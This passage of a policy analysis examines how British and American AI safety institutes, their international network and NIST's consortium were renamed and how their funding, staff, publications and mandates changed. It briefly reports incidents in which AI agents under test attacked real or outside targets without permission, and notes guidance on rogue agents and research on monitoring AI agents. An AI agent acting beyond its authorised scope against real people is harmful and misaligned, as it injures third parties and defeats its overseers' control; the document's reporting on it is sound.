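Rishi Sunak's government started the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million. DSIT then promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Labour broadly kept this pledge. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute was allocated £240 million, announced in June 2025, four months after the renaming.

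The AI Security Institute says on its website that its funding is £66 million a financial year. At that rate, £240 million would last just over three and a half years. DSIT gave no annual figure in 2023, so these figures don't show whether the budget rose or fell after the name change, though they do rule out a collapse.

According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The institute may receive some of this money, but its share is unclear, and most of the total could go to ordinary cyber defence.

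The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of that year. By May it had more than 30. According to its About page, it now has more than 100 technical staff. "Technical staff" may be a broader category than "technical researchers", but the increase is too large for a change of definition to explain all of it. The institute therefore didn't have to take people from old teams to staff new ones.

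The institute's senior appointments suggest continuity in the science and a closer connection with government. Ian Hogarth, chair since 2023, is still listed in that post. Summerfield, the chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and the chief technology officer Jade Leung are still listed too, and all three were there before the renaming. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. The interim director on the same list, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. By the end of November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. If the renaming had driven out the scientists who wanted to study loss of control or social effects, the departures should have shown first among these senior staff.

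The criminal misuse team's task was to find out where advanced models make crime easier. Crime was already within the institute's remit, since DSIT had mentioned cyber-crime in 2023. The team put more people on the subject and made the Home Office a more direct user of the findings.

Later in 2025, the AI Security Institute set up a team on social effects, the Societal Resilience Team, which received less attention. Its job is to monitor how organisations deploy frontier AI, give the government evidence about the risks, and develop policy proposals, using some methods from the social sciences. Its creation suggests that the institute had not limited its work to threats from criminals and spies. The existing Human Influence team, which studies persuasion, deception and emotional attachment to AI, also continued.

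### What the institute published

The institute published 97 blog posts between February 2024 and 26 October 2026. Each post counts once in the table below, under the main subject of its title and summary. Two of the 2025 posts came out in the two weeks before the renaming. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting.

| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 26 October | Total |
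|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks, cyber defence and crime | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Safeguards and attacks on AI systems | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Loss of control, alignment and oversight | 1 | 7 | 10 | 18 |
| Human influence and society | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Bias or discrimination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation methods, tools and safety cases | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
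| News, partnerships, grants and work on several subjects | 13 | 9 | 8 | 30 |
| All posts | 23 | 33 | 41 | 97 |

The 2024 column is a poor baseline. More than half of that year's posts were news or covered several subjects together, including the May results on cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, so the zeros for those subjects don't mean that nobody was working on them. One of the 2024 posts on safety cases was also mainly about loss of control. The comparison between 2025 and 2026 is more reliable, but it only shows changes that came after the first months under the new name.

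Posts on loss of control rose from seven in 2025 to ten in the first ten months of 2026. If "security" had pushed out the study of models that act against their operators, that number should have fallen. The ten include three posts about agents that attacked outside or simulated targets without permission. Counting those three as cyber research would give 13 posts on cyber and crime and leave seven on loss of control, the same number as in all of 2025.

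Progress in the models explains the faster growth of cyber research better than the institute's new name does. In 2026 the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Cyber-attacks had been in the institute's remit from the beginning, so it would surely have written about this progress under its old name too.

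An accident affected this work more visibly than the renaming did. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how staff paused their highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during a test. They could resume most evaluation only around the start of October. The institute's blog has no new measurement of a model's cyber ability between 23 July and 26 October, and someone who knew about the renaming but not the accident could easily mistake that gap for an effect of the renaming.

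Only three of the twelve posts on cyber and crime are mainly about crime: an overview in mid-2025, the institute's approach to child sexual abuse material in December 2025, and a framework for fraud and cybercrime in early 2026. That is a small public record for a team that ministers announced alongside the new name. It may understate the team's work, since its main audience is police and the Home Office, and the institute withholds some of its research as too sensitive. Similar secrecy affects the count for chemistry and biology. The 2025 agenda lists dual-use science as a priority but gives no details.

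The posts on society include a September 2025 study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and research on AI persuasion published in *Science* that December. In 2026 the institute added work on chatbot flattery, whether AI systems admit to being AI, productivity at work, and what people use AI agents for. The voter study is close to the topic of misinformation, which Sunak's government had mentioned together with bias in 2023. Research on misleading people could continue under "human influence", but research on unintended discrimination had no similar route into a security institute. The reason may be that it is easy to imagine someone misleading voters on purpose.

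The counts for bias are zero both before and after the renaming. They support Kyle's claim that bias had not been central, but they can't measure what Birtwistle thought the country would lose, which was research the institute had promised but not yet done.

### What a "security" institute studies in December 2026

In the first days of December 2026, the institute published reports on models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks and on oversight, meaning people's ability to track what AI agents do and to work out afterwards what happened. Research on cyber-attacks fits the new name well. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) calls oversight "an increasingly critical part of AI safety". An agent can do something undesirable without anyone being able to tell, even when no criminal or foreign state is involved. Oversight therefore belongs to loss of control,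 and the staff who study it evidently still think of their field as safety.

This was also the year's main political concern. On 29 November the two directors wrote to the prime minister, and the institute published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) the next day. They warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as quoted in a Reuters story in the Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They thought it possible, though highly uncertain, that AI capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

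Meyer was therefore wrong to infer in February 2025 that the institute was no longer focusing on AI running amok. Kyle's letter had left room for work on loss of control, and staff pursued it. It helped that the subject had been in the remit since 2023 and that the people who studied it had stayed. Bias was also in the founding remit, but the minister had excluded it by name.

Burnham's response enlarged the institute's mandate again. The Prime Minister's Office announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, and that other countries could draw on its expertise. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027, so the government is asking the AI Security Institute to help write an agreement about safety. Nobody seems to have proposed changing the name back.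 The institute's mission, to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, would fit either name, and its homepage describes the goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial".

### The international network becomes a measurement network

Britain also coordinates the network that links its institute with nine others. Members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's subsequent press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development, but does not explain why the old name was unsuitable. The American member had lost "Safety"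 from its own name six months earlier, so a neutral title may have made membership easier to defend in Washington, though the members did not give this as a reason.

The change of purpose is clearer in the network's documents than in the British institute's. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) uses the word "safety" more than a dozen times and includes "minimize harm" among its aims. Its four priorities are research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Inclusion here means sharing information and technical tools with countries at every level of development so that more people can take part in AI safety work.

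In the December 2025 press release, "safety" appears only as part of the old name, and "risk" and "harm" do not appear at all. Officials wrote about rigorous measurement, public trust, and the jobs and innovations that wider use of AI might bring. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". The 2024 statement had also mentioned trust and the benefits of AI, but the 2025 release left out the danger that had given the members a reason for measurement.

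Technical research, testing and guidance have survived the change of name. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, finished in time for a meeting in Seoul that July. The document advises outside evaluators on choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and keeping usable records. Evaluators need all of this whether they are testing a model for help with nerve agents or testing a customer service bot. There is less evidence of inclusion. Kenya remains a member of the network, and the institute wrote of AI crossing borders and languages, but it mentioned no programme to share tools with poorer countries.

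Individual members have restored some of the missing purpose. Singapore's institute wrote a companion paper on testing whole AI systems, which includes identifying the relevant risks as one of the tasks. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about evaluations while withholding details that could help people misuse chemical, biological or cyber knowledge. The French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to decide first whose decision the test should inform and what result would change it. An evaluator who follows that advice must have some harm or use in mind before starting.

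Countries did not have to rename their national bodies to match the new title. France's is called the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, while Australia, Canada and Singapore still had AI Safety Institutes in mid-2026.

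## The United States: one institute, three names

The American institute has changed its name twice, and its official tasks have stayed almost the same since the first change. Its worst months came between the two changes, in the spring and early summer of 2026, when the White House removed a new director after four days, President Trump gave the government's classified model tests to other agencies, and officials ordered the institute to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. It has since resumed publishing, but all the models it has reviewed on its own public lists since 2024 are Chinese.

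### How the institute lost "safety"

President Biden's administration announced the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Its job was to develop standards and guidelines for safe AI and to evaluate the security of new models, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025). National security was already part of the institute's work when "safety" was in its name. In late 2024 it set up a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. TRAINS was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

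Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI after returning to office, but this didn't abolish the institute. The mass firing of probationary employees in February 2025 was a more serious threat. Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and NIST's director had left at the start of the year, so neither organization had a permanent leader to defend it. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the institute narrowly escaped the worst of the cuts.

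Howard Lutnick, who became commerce secretary that same week, did not seem hostile to the institute. Meyer recalled that at his confirmation hearing Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI. Lutnick also wanted a "light-touch model" for AI, in which the United States would set standards and the rest of the world would adopt them, as he thought had happened in cybersecurity. Several months later, he added the word "standards" to the institute's name.

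The new name could easily have kept "safety". In May 2025, two people familiar with the matter told Axios that the administration was about to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. Within weeks, "Safety and Leadership" had become "Standards and Innovation". Officials seem to have settled most of the institute's tasks before they settled its name, but the agenda-drift argument depends on the opposite order.

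### The tasks before and after June 2025

Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he criticized his predecessors, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He still made national security the main test for the institute's own work, promising that CAISI would keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards".

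The department published a list of six tasks with the statement. The biggest changes concern other countries.

| Kind of work | AI Safety Institute, 2023 to early 2025 | CAISI's task list, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to study capabilities and safety risks | Voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security |
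| Guidance | Guidelines for safe AI, including two drafts on preventing misuse | Guidelines on measuring and improving security, and help with voluntary standards |
| Work with other agencies | The TRAINS taskforce | Coordination with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies and the White House science office |
| Foreign AI systems | Not a prominent subject of its publications | Assessments of adversaries' systems, of hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and of international competition |
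| Diplomacy | An international network to advance AI safety | Resistance to foreign regulation of American technology, and American dominance of AI standards |

Testing, guidance and coordination are recognisably the same work in both columns. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the institute's primary role as more or less unchanged, and the renaming as one of several cases in which Trump's rhetoric on AI differed from Biden's but the activities continued. Carson agreed. Quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and attributed it to support from both parties, industry and the public. Carson's group campaigns for the institute, so he had good reason to present the change favourably. But events in the following year mostly supported him,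 as the institute continued testing models with companies and its taskforce expanded.

He also warned that the institute would need enough resources and authority. Lutnick's list gave it no authority, and developers could refuse to sign agreements. Because no law defined the institute's role, a commerce secretary could change its mandate with a press release, as Lutnick had just done.

The reason for the work did change. In 2024 the institute had helped found a network whose members wanted to reduce harm from AI everywhere. From June 2025 its international task was to protect American companies from other governments' rules and to win the contest over standards. By March 2026 the institute was describing itself in similar terms. In slides for an advisory committee, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American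 AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of those headings indicated that the institute also tested whether models would help someone make a biological weapon. Slide headings are a crude guide to the staff's daily work, but an advisory committee can use them to decide what to ask about.

Under the 2025 list, the institute was to lead "unclassified" evaluations. That word turned out to matter more than it had seemed to, because a year later the White House decided that the most sensitive tests should be classified, and the institute's mandate gave it no claim to them.

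### The third name

The second renaming changed the institute's name but almost nothing about its tasks. Under Trump's "super intelligence" order, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On the institute's page, NIST repeats the six tasks of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other change replaces two references to the Information Technology Laboratory, NIST's computing division, with "NIST staff". That may reflect some reorganisation inside NIST, but none of the tasks depends on it.

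"Super intelligence" ordinarily means AI far more capable than people. The institute did not gain a task about controlling such systems, which suggests that names do not directly shape mandates. The page still has a post on "AI agent evaluations" and a report with CAISI in its title.

### Money and people

The institute receives $10 million a year. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026 put this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July 2026, gave a figure of about $15 million for the year because it included half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that the institute is spending over two years. On that basis, the British institute has almost six times the money. It also has more than three times the staff, even though most of the leading AI companies are based in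 the United States.

In late June 2026 the House science committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the institute's present role into law and raise its annual funding to $20 million. Some members wanted closer to the $100 million that Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had proposed in a broader draft bill, but a House rule barred the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the institute could do much the same as now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

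The institute's leadership has been less stable than its budget. Collin Burns, a well-regarded former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, and Transformer reported that this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then, and the Associated Press reported that other people had left too.

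The institute's technical staff kept a better reputation. In July, Transformer described them as some of the strongest technical people in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer gave his post as head of AI safety, more than a year after Lutnick had removed "safety" from the institute's name.

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official attributed the move to coordination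 problems with the Commerce Department. The request for informal reports to the White House became public the next month, when two former officials described it to the Associated Press.

Critics feared that officials might alter or mute the institute's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring prominence, and perhaps money. Events earlier in the year give the hopeful view some support. When the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the institute had apparently tested the technology only days before and Fall had received a briefing on its capabilities, yet Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. Advisers and cabinet members with access to Trump shaped it, so an institute closer to them might have more influence. But its staff would also be closer to Cairncross, one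 of the officials who had told the institute to stop publishing.

### The order of June 2026

In May 2026 the institute had looked stronger than at any time since its founding. It signed agreements to test the most advanced models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, had kept the company out of the institute's work with industry under Biden. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a "sharp change" for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, the institute had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and the federal AI Action Plan. Microsoft wrote in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that its agreements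 with the American and British institutes were meant to reduce risks to national security and "large-scale public safety".

The Commerce Department then took the section about the three agreements off its website during the same month, without explanation.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He asked companies to voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release (an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90) and to help choose "trusted partners" who would get early access. He also ordered a clearinghouse through which agencies, technology companies and operators of infrastructure such as hospitals would find and fix flaws in AI software. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) called the order a major shift from the administration's hands-off approach. Even with the shorter review period,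 the president had now explicitly asked for pre-release testing, which gave the institute's field more weight than it had ever had under a "safety" label.

The institute itself got little of the work. Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well models can carry out cyber-attacks. The three agencies would also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. These details come from the *CAISI Letter* (2026), in which Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to what followed.

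A shortage of capacity at the institute does not explain this choice well. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that the administration had cut CISA's own staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Some officials thought Trump was giving a new group work that CAISI already did, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

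One week after the order, the Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. Internal testing was to continue. The officials feared that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. OpenAI had asked for a stronger CAISI the week before.

Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He accepted that the NSA had expertise the institute lacked and that foreign states might steal or corrupt American technology. He defended openness on commercial grounds, arguing that the institute's public findings on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products, and that companies and outside researchers build on published tests. He asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISI work together and to allow publication "to the extent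 possible".

The administration has been secretive about the wider testing system as well. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that it had still not released the text. Reuters described CAISSI as having a role in the framework. Without the text, outsiders could not tell whether the institute would run the tests, advise the people who did, or just receive the results.

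### What the institute published

The table below counts 27 items from 2024 to 5 December 2026, each once under its main subject. They come from NIST's lists of the institute's news and publications and from NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The lists omit at least one research post, so the figures are minimums.

| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 5 December | Total |
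|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of American models | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reviews of Chinese models | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Guidance and methods for testing, monitoring and managing AI | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Agreements, partnerships, consultations and other news | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| All items | 8 | 5 | 14 | 27 |

The institute published the fewest items in 2025, the year of the threatened firings and the first renaming. Two of that year's five items came out before Lutnick's announcement. Output nearly tripled in 2026 despite the halt, so the institute's trouble is not simply that it publishes less than before.

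The institute continued to produce guidance through both changes of name. In 2024 and early 2025 it drafted advice on preventing the misuse of powerful models. In 2026 it produced guides to benchmark testing, the statistics of evaluations and monitoring AI systems after release, as well as the draft on uplift studies. Like most testing standards, these guides are more about how to measure than about which harms to look for.

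The October 2026 guidance is an exception. It covers incidents in which AI agents go out of control during training and testing, and NSA (2026) names CAISSI as one of the bodies behind it. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the guidance's ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. After the incidents of that summer, loss of control clearly fell within the "demonstrable risks" in Lutnick's list.

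The reviews of models changed most. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published two joint tests of American models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The five later reviews on the lists cover models from three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI.

The June 2026 halt didn't last long for these assessments. On 17 July the institute released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The institute judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) when it was released. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison, and allowed it to help develop cyber-attacks. Six days later the institute and its British counterpart released NIST's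 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The Kimi K3 review illustrates what the institute can still do in public. The testers gave each model initial access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. According to the review, success in this test doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-defended company, because the network had no active defenders and a deliberately planted way through.

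American models therefore still appear in the institute's reports, but as the standard for measuring Chinese ones. The Associated Press reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. That was too sweeping, because the institute had by then published three reviews and the incident guidance since the halt. According to the same story, members of Congress began asking in August why the institute had stopped releasing reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing. They were presumably asking about American systems, since the reviews of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were already public.

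### Four explanations for the decline

The timing of the institute's troubles doesn't fit very well with the renaming as their cause, though critics could note that after losing "safety" from its name it lost its director, its voice on American models and its place in the most sensitive tests. The threat of mass firings came before the name changed. The ten months after the change were fairly good and ended with new agreements in preparation. The serious damage began in April 2026, nowhere near a change of name. Britain's AI Security Institute went on publishing findings about American companies' models throughout 2026, including an account of its own testing accident. "Security" was at least as likely as "standards" to invite secrecy, so the label alone cannot have silenced the American institute.

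The priorities that came with the new name are harder to dismiss. Lutnick's task list included assessing adversaries' systems, NIST's slides of March 2026 listed competition with China among its main concerns, and the institute's reviews followed these priorities. This began long before the halt, as the institute's lists include no separate review of an American model between the end of 2024 and June 2026. The task list allowed reviews of American models, since it mentions "U.S. and adversary" systems, but reviews of Chinese models suited the administration better and could not embarrass a company that had volunteered its model for testing. That looks like agenda drift, though it followed the change of government at least as closely as the change of name.

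Lack of money is a good explanation for the American institute's small output. The British institute published 41 blog posts in 2026 up to late October, and the American institute published about a third as many items in the year to early December, which is close to the ratio of their staff numbers. The lists are not strictly comparable, since the British posts include short news items, but there is no sign that American staff publish much less per head. A small team may also find fewer flaws. Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. But lack of money does not explain why CAISI's reports stopped in June 2026, since it had just as little money in May, when it published its review of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and money had nothing to do with Burns's removal.

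White House control explains those events far better. White House officials removed Burns, and Cairncross was among those who stopped the reports. The order of 2 June bypassed the institute even though some people in the administration thought the institute was already doing the work. It is less clear what the White House wanted from this control. Burns's removal seems to have come from a quarrel with Anthropic. The planned transfer of staff in October might have been an attempt to use the institute more, after months of hardly using it.

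The remaining explanation is that national security work brings secrecy. A public report on a weakness in an American model might help a foreign government exploit it, while a report on a weakness in a Chinese model mainly warns American customers. This would explain why the halt soon ended for Chinese models but apparently not for American ones. The NSA's control over sharing assessments also fits this explanation.

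British practice makes secrecy a weaker excuse for not publishing. Britain's AI Security Institute withholds some research as too sensitive, but it has published results on the cyber-attack abilities of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Chinese officials can already read those results, so an American report on the same abilities would have revealed little more. Budd's letter also weakens the excuse, because he shared the administration's fears about foreign adversaries and still wanted the findings published. If those fears were the only reason for holding back, the American institute could at least publish general conclusions about American models and leave out technical details that would help an attacker.

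## Rewording agency documents by instruction

The institute's renaming was part of a wider rewording of American government documents about AI. In March 2025 NIST rewrote its agreement with the outside researchers who work with the institute. In May 2026 it renamed and reorganised its consortium of outside organisations, and that September President Trump told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST changed tasks as well as words in both revisions, while Trump's order changed almost nothing except words, which makes it a useful comparison.

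### What officials can reword

Government managers can tell staff what to write in letters, speeches, websites and reports without a law or even a formal order. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would "officially" change the name of AI. The same day Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, emailed the bureau that runs American missions to the UN and told staff to replace every reference to "artificial intelligence" in their documents and positions with "super intelligence". Lee (2026), in *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’*, reported the email a day later. Trump did not sign the order changing the name until 29 September.

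Contracts are harder to reword, because the other party has to agree. Organisations in NIST's consortium sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract under which outsiders work with a US federal laboratory. Each member must sign any new terms NIST drafts before they take effect.

Only Congress can amend statutes, including those that define AI and set the duties of agencies such as NIST. But laws on research are often broad, so officials can change an agency's priorities a good deal without a change in the law.

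### The partner agreement of March 2025

Wired reported on the new agreement that month, and EMEA Tribune reprinted the story as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

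The deletions from the list of skills could have been only a change of label, since a chemist who tests whether models will help someone make a nerve agent has the same skills whether or not NIST calls them "AI safety". NIST also deleted some of the work, removing references to tools for authenticating content, tracking its provenance (where it came from) and labelling synthetic content. Such tools help people recognise deepfakes, and Wired interpreted the change as a sign of less interest in misinformation. NIST also asked one working group to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position", which gave the group a new purpose, though it might have built much the same tools anyway.

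Replacing "fairness" with "ideological bias" changed the subject of the research. Fairness researchers audit a system's decisions about people, whereas someone studying ideological bias might compare a chatbot's answers to questions from the political left and right. These projects need different test data and different criteria for a good result. Ideological bias is a legitimate research subject, and Wired cited a 2021 study which found that Twitter's recommendation algorithm was more likely to show users right-leaning perspectives. But one researcher at a partner organisation, who requested anonymity for fear of reprisals, worried that discrimination by income or other demographics would now go unchecked.

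Another researcher, who had worked with the institute, asked what it even meant "for humans to flourish". The Republican Party's 2024 platform, as quoted by The National, had already supported AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". In an executive order of January 2025, Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias". By March, NIST had put "human flourishing" and "ideological bias" into a technical agreement.

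Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit that worked with the institute, told Wired that the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". She was not surprised that the institute had to rewrite its plan to survive. Wired could not establish whether anyone at the White House was involved. The borrowed phrases make her account plausible, but NIST's managers might have copied them without being asked, since the agency had just lost dozens of employees and needed to look cooperative.

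In *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, Whitford (2025) reported in April that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their public partners. The administration continued the rewording in its AI Action Plan of July, telling NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, noted that the administration also told agencies to buy large language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The purchasing rule was more likely than the deletions to change what developers do, because a company can ignore a voluntary guide more easily than a condition for winning federal contracts.

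According to Wired, it was uncertain whether the new agreement would much affect most researchers' work. Outsiders could not easily find out later, because NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The deletion of the work on provenance is clear evidence that the mandate changed, but no public output shows how far members' research changed with it.

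### The consortium's new name and task groups

NIST launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2024 with about 200 members. The Biden administration had set it up to support "safe and trustworthy AI", according to The National. On 29 May 2026, when the consortium had about 280 members, NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop traced the change to the AI Action Plan, in which the administration recommended that the consortium help build a measurement science to "promote the development of AI". NIST wrote in its announcement that the consortium would continue "some of its previous work" but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including wider use of AI developed in the United States.

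Six task groups are to do the work.

| Task group | Its job |
|---|---|
| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | Write early drafts of standards for checking that a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use |
| Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | Help develop a tool kit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Identify gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation, and rank them |
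| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Look for ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on models |
| AI Documentation Cards | Provide templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Share methods of measurement and evaluation relevant to chemical and biological security |

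The groups on standards, evaluation methods and documentation could serve almost any AI project, and NIST described them without mentioning any particular harm. The other groups deal with risks or failures, so NIST did not abandon those subjects when it dropped "safety" from the name.

The chemical and biological group is the only one that NIST identified as coming from the earlier consortium. NIST is "restarting" the group, which implies that its work had stopped. The restart came in the same announcement that removed the word "safety", which counts against the view that work disappears along with the word. The group already had "security" in its name, which may have helped.

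NIST did not say whether the other five groups were new or had predecessors under other names, so the subjects in the March 2025 agreement are a better basis for comparison than the group titles. NIST deleted work on provenance and on labelling synthetic content from that agreement, and neither subject appears in the description of any group in 2026. Misinformation does appear, under BENGAL, which NIST runs with IARPA, a research agency that serves the intelligence services. The concern there is that intelligence analysts could be misled, and the group aims to let them use language models with confidence, so a study of how deepfakes mislead voters would not obviously belong.

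The 2026 announcement also omits "ideological bias", which NIST had asked members to prioritise in 2025. The phrase may survive in the members' agreement, and BENGAL could cover the subject, but NIST did not give it a group of its own. The deletions of 2025 seem to have lasted better than the addition, perhaps because a new task, unlike a deletion, needs people who are willing and able to take it on.

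Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. New applicants send a letter of interest and then sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), and NIST admits organisations with relevant technical skills in the order they apply. A university that joined in 2024 to work on safe and trustworthy AI therefore had to decide whether it also wanted to promote American AI. The amendment covers only what members do together through NIST, so the university could sign it and still study deepfakes with other funding. But it could no longer have used the consortium to turn that research into shared guidelines.

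NIST made these changes without a new law. It cited its duties under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which predates the consortium, along with Trump's order of January 2025 and the AI Action Plan. A president or agency head with different priorities could presumably use the same Act to change the consortium's purpose again.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

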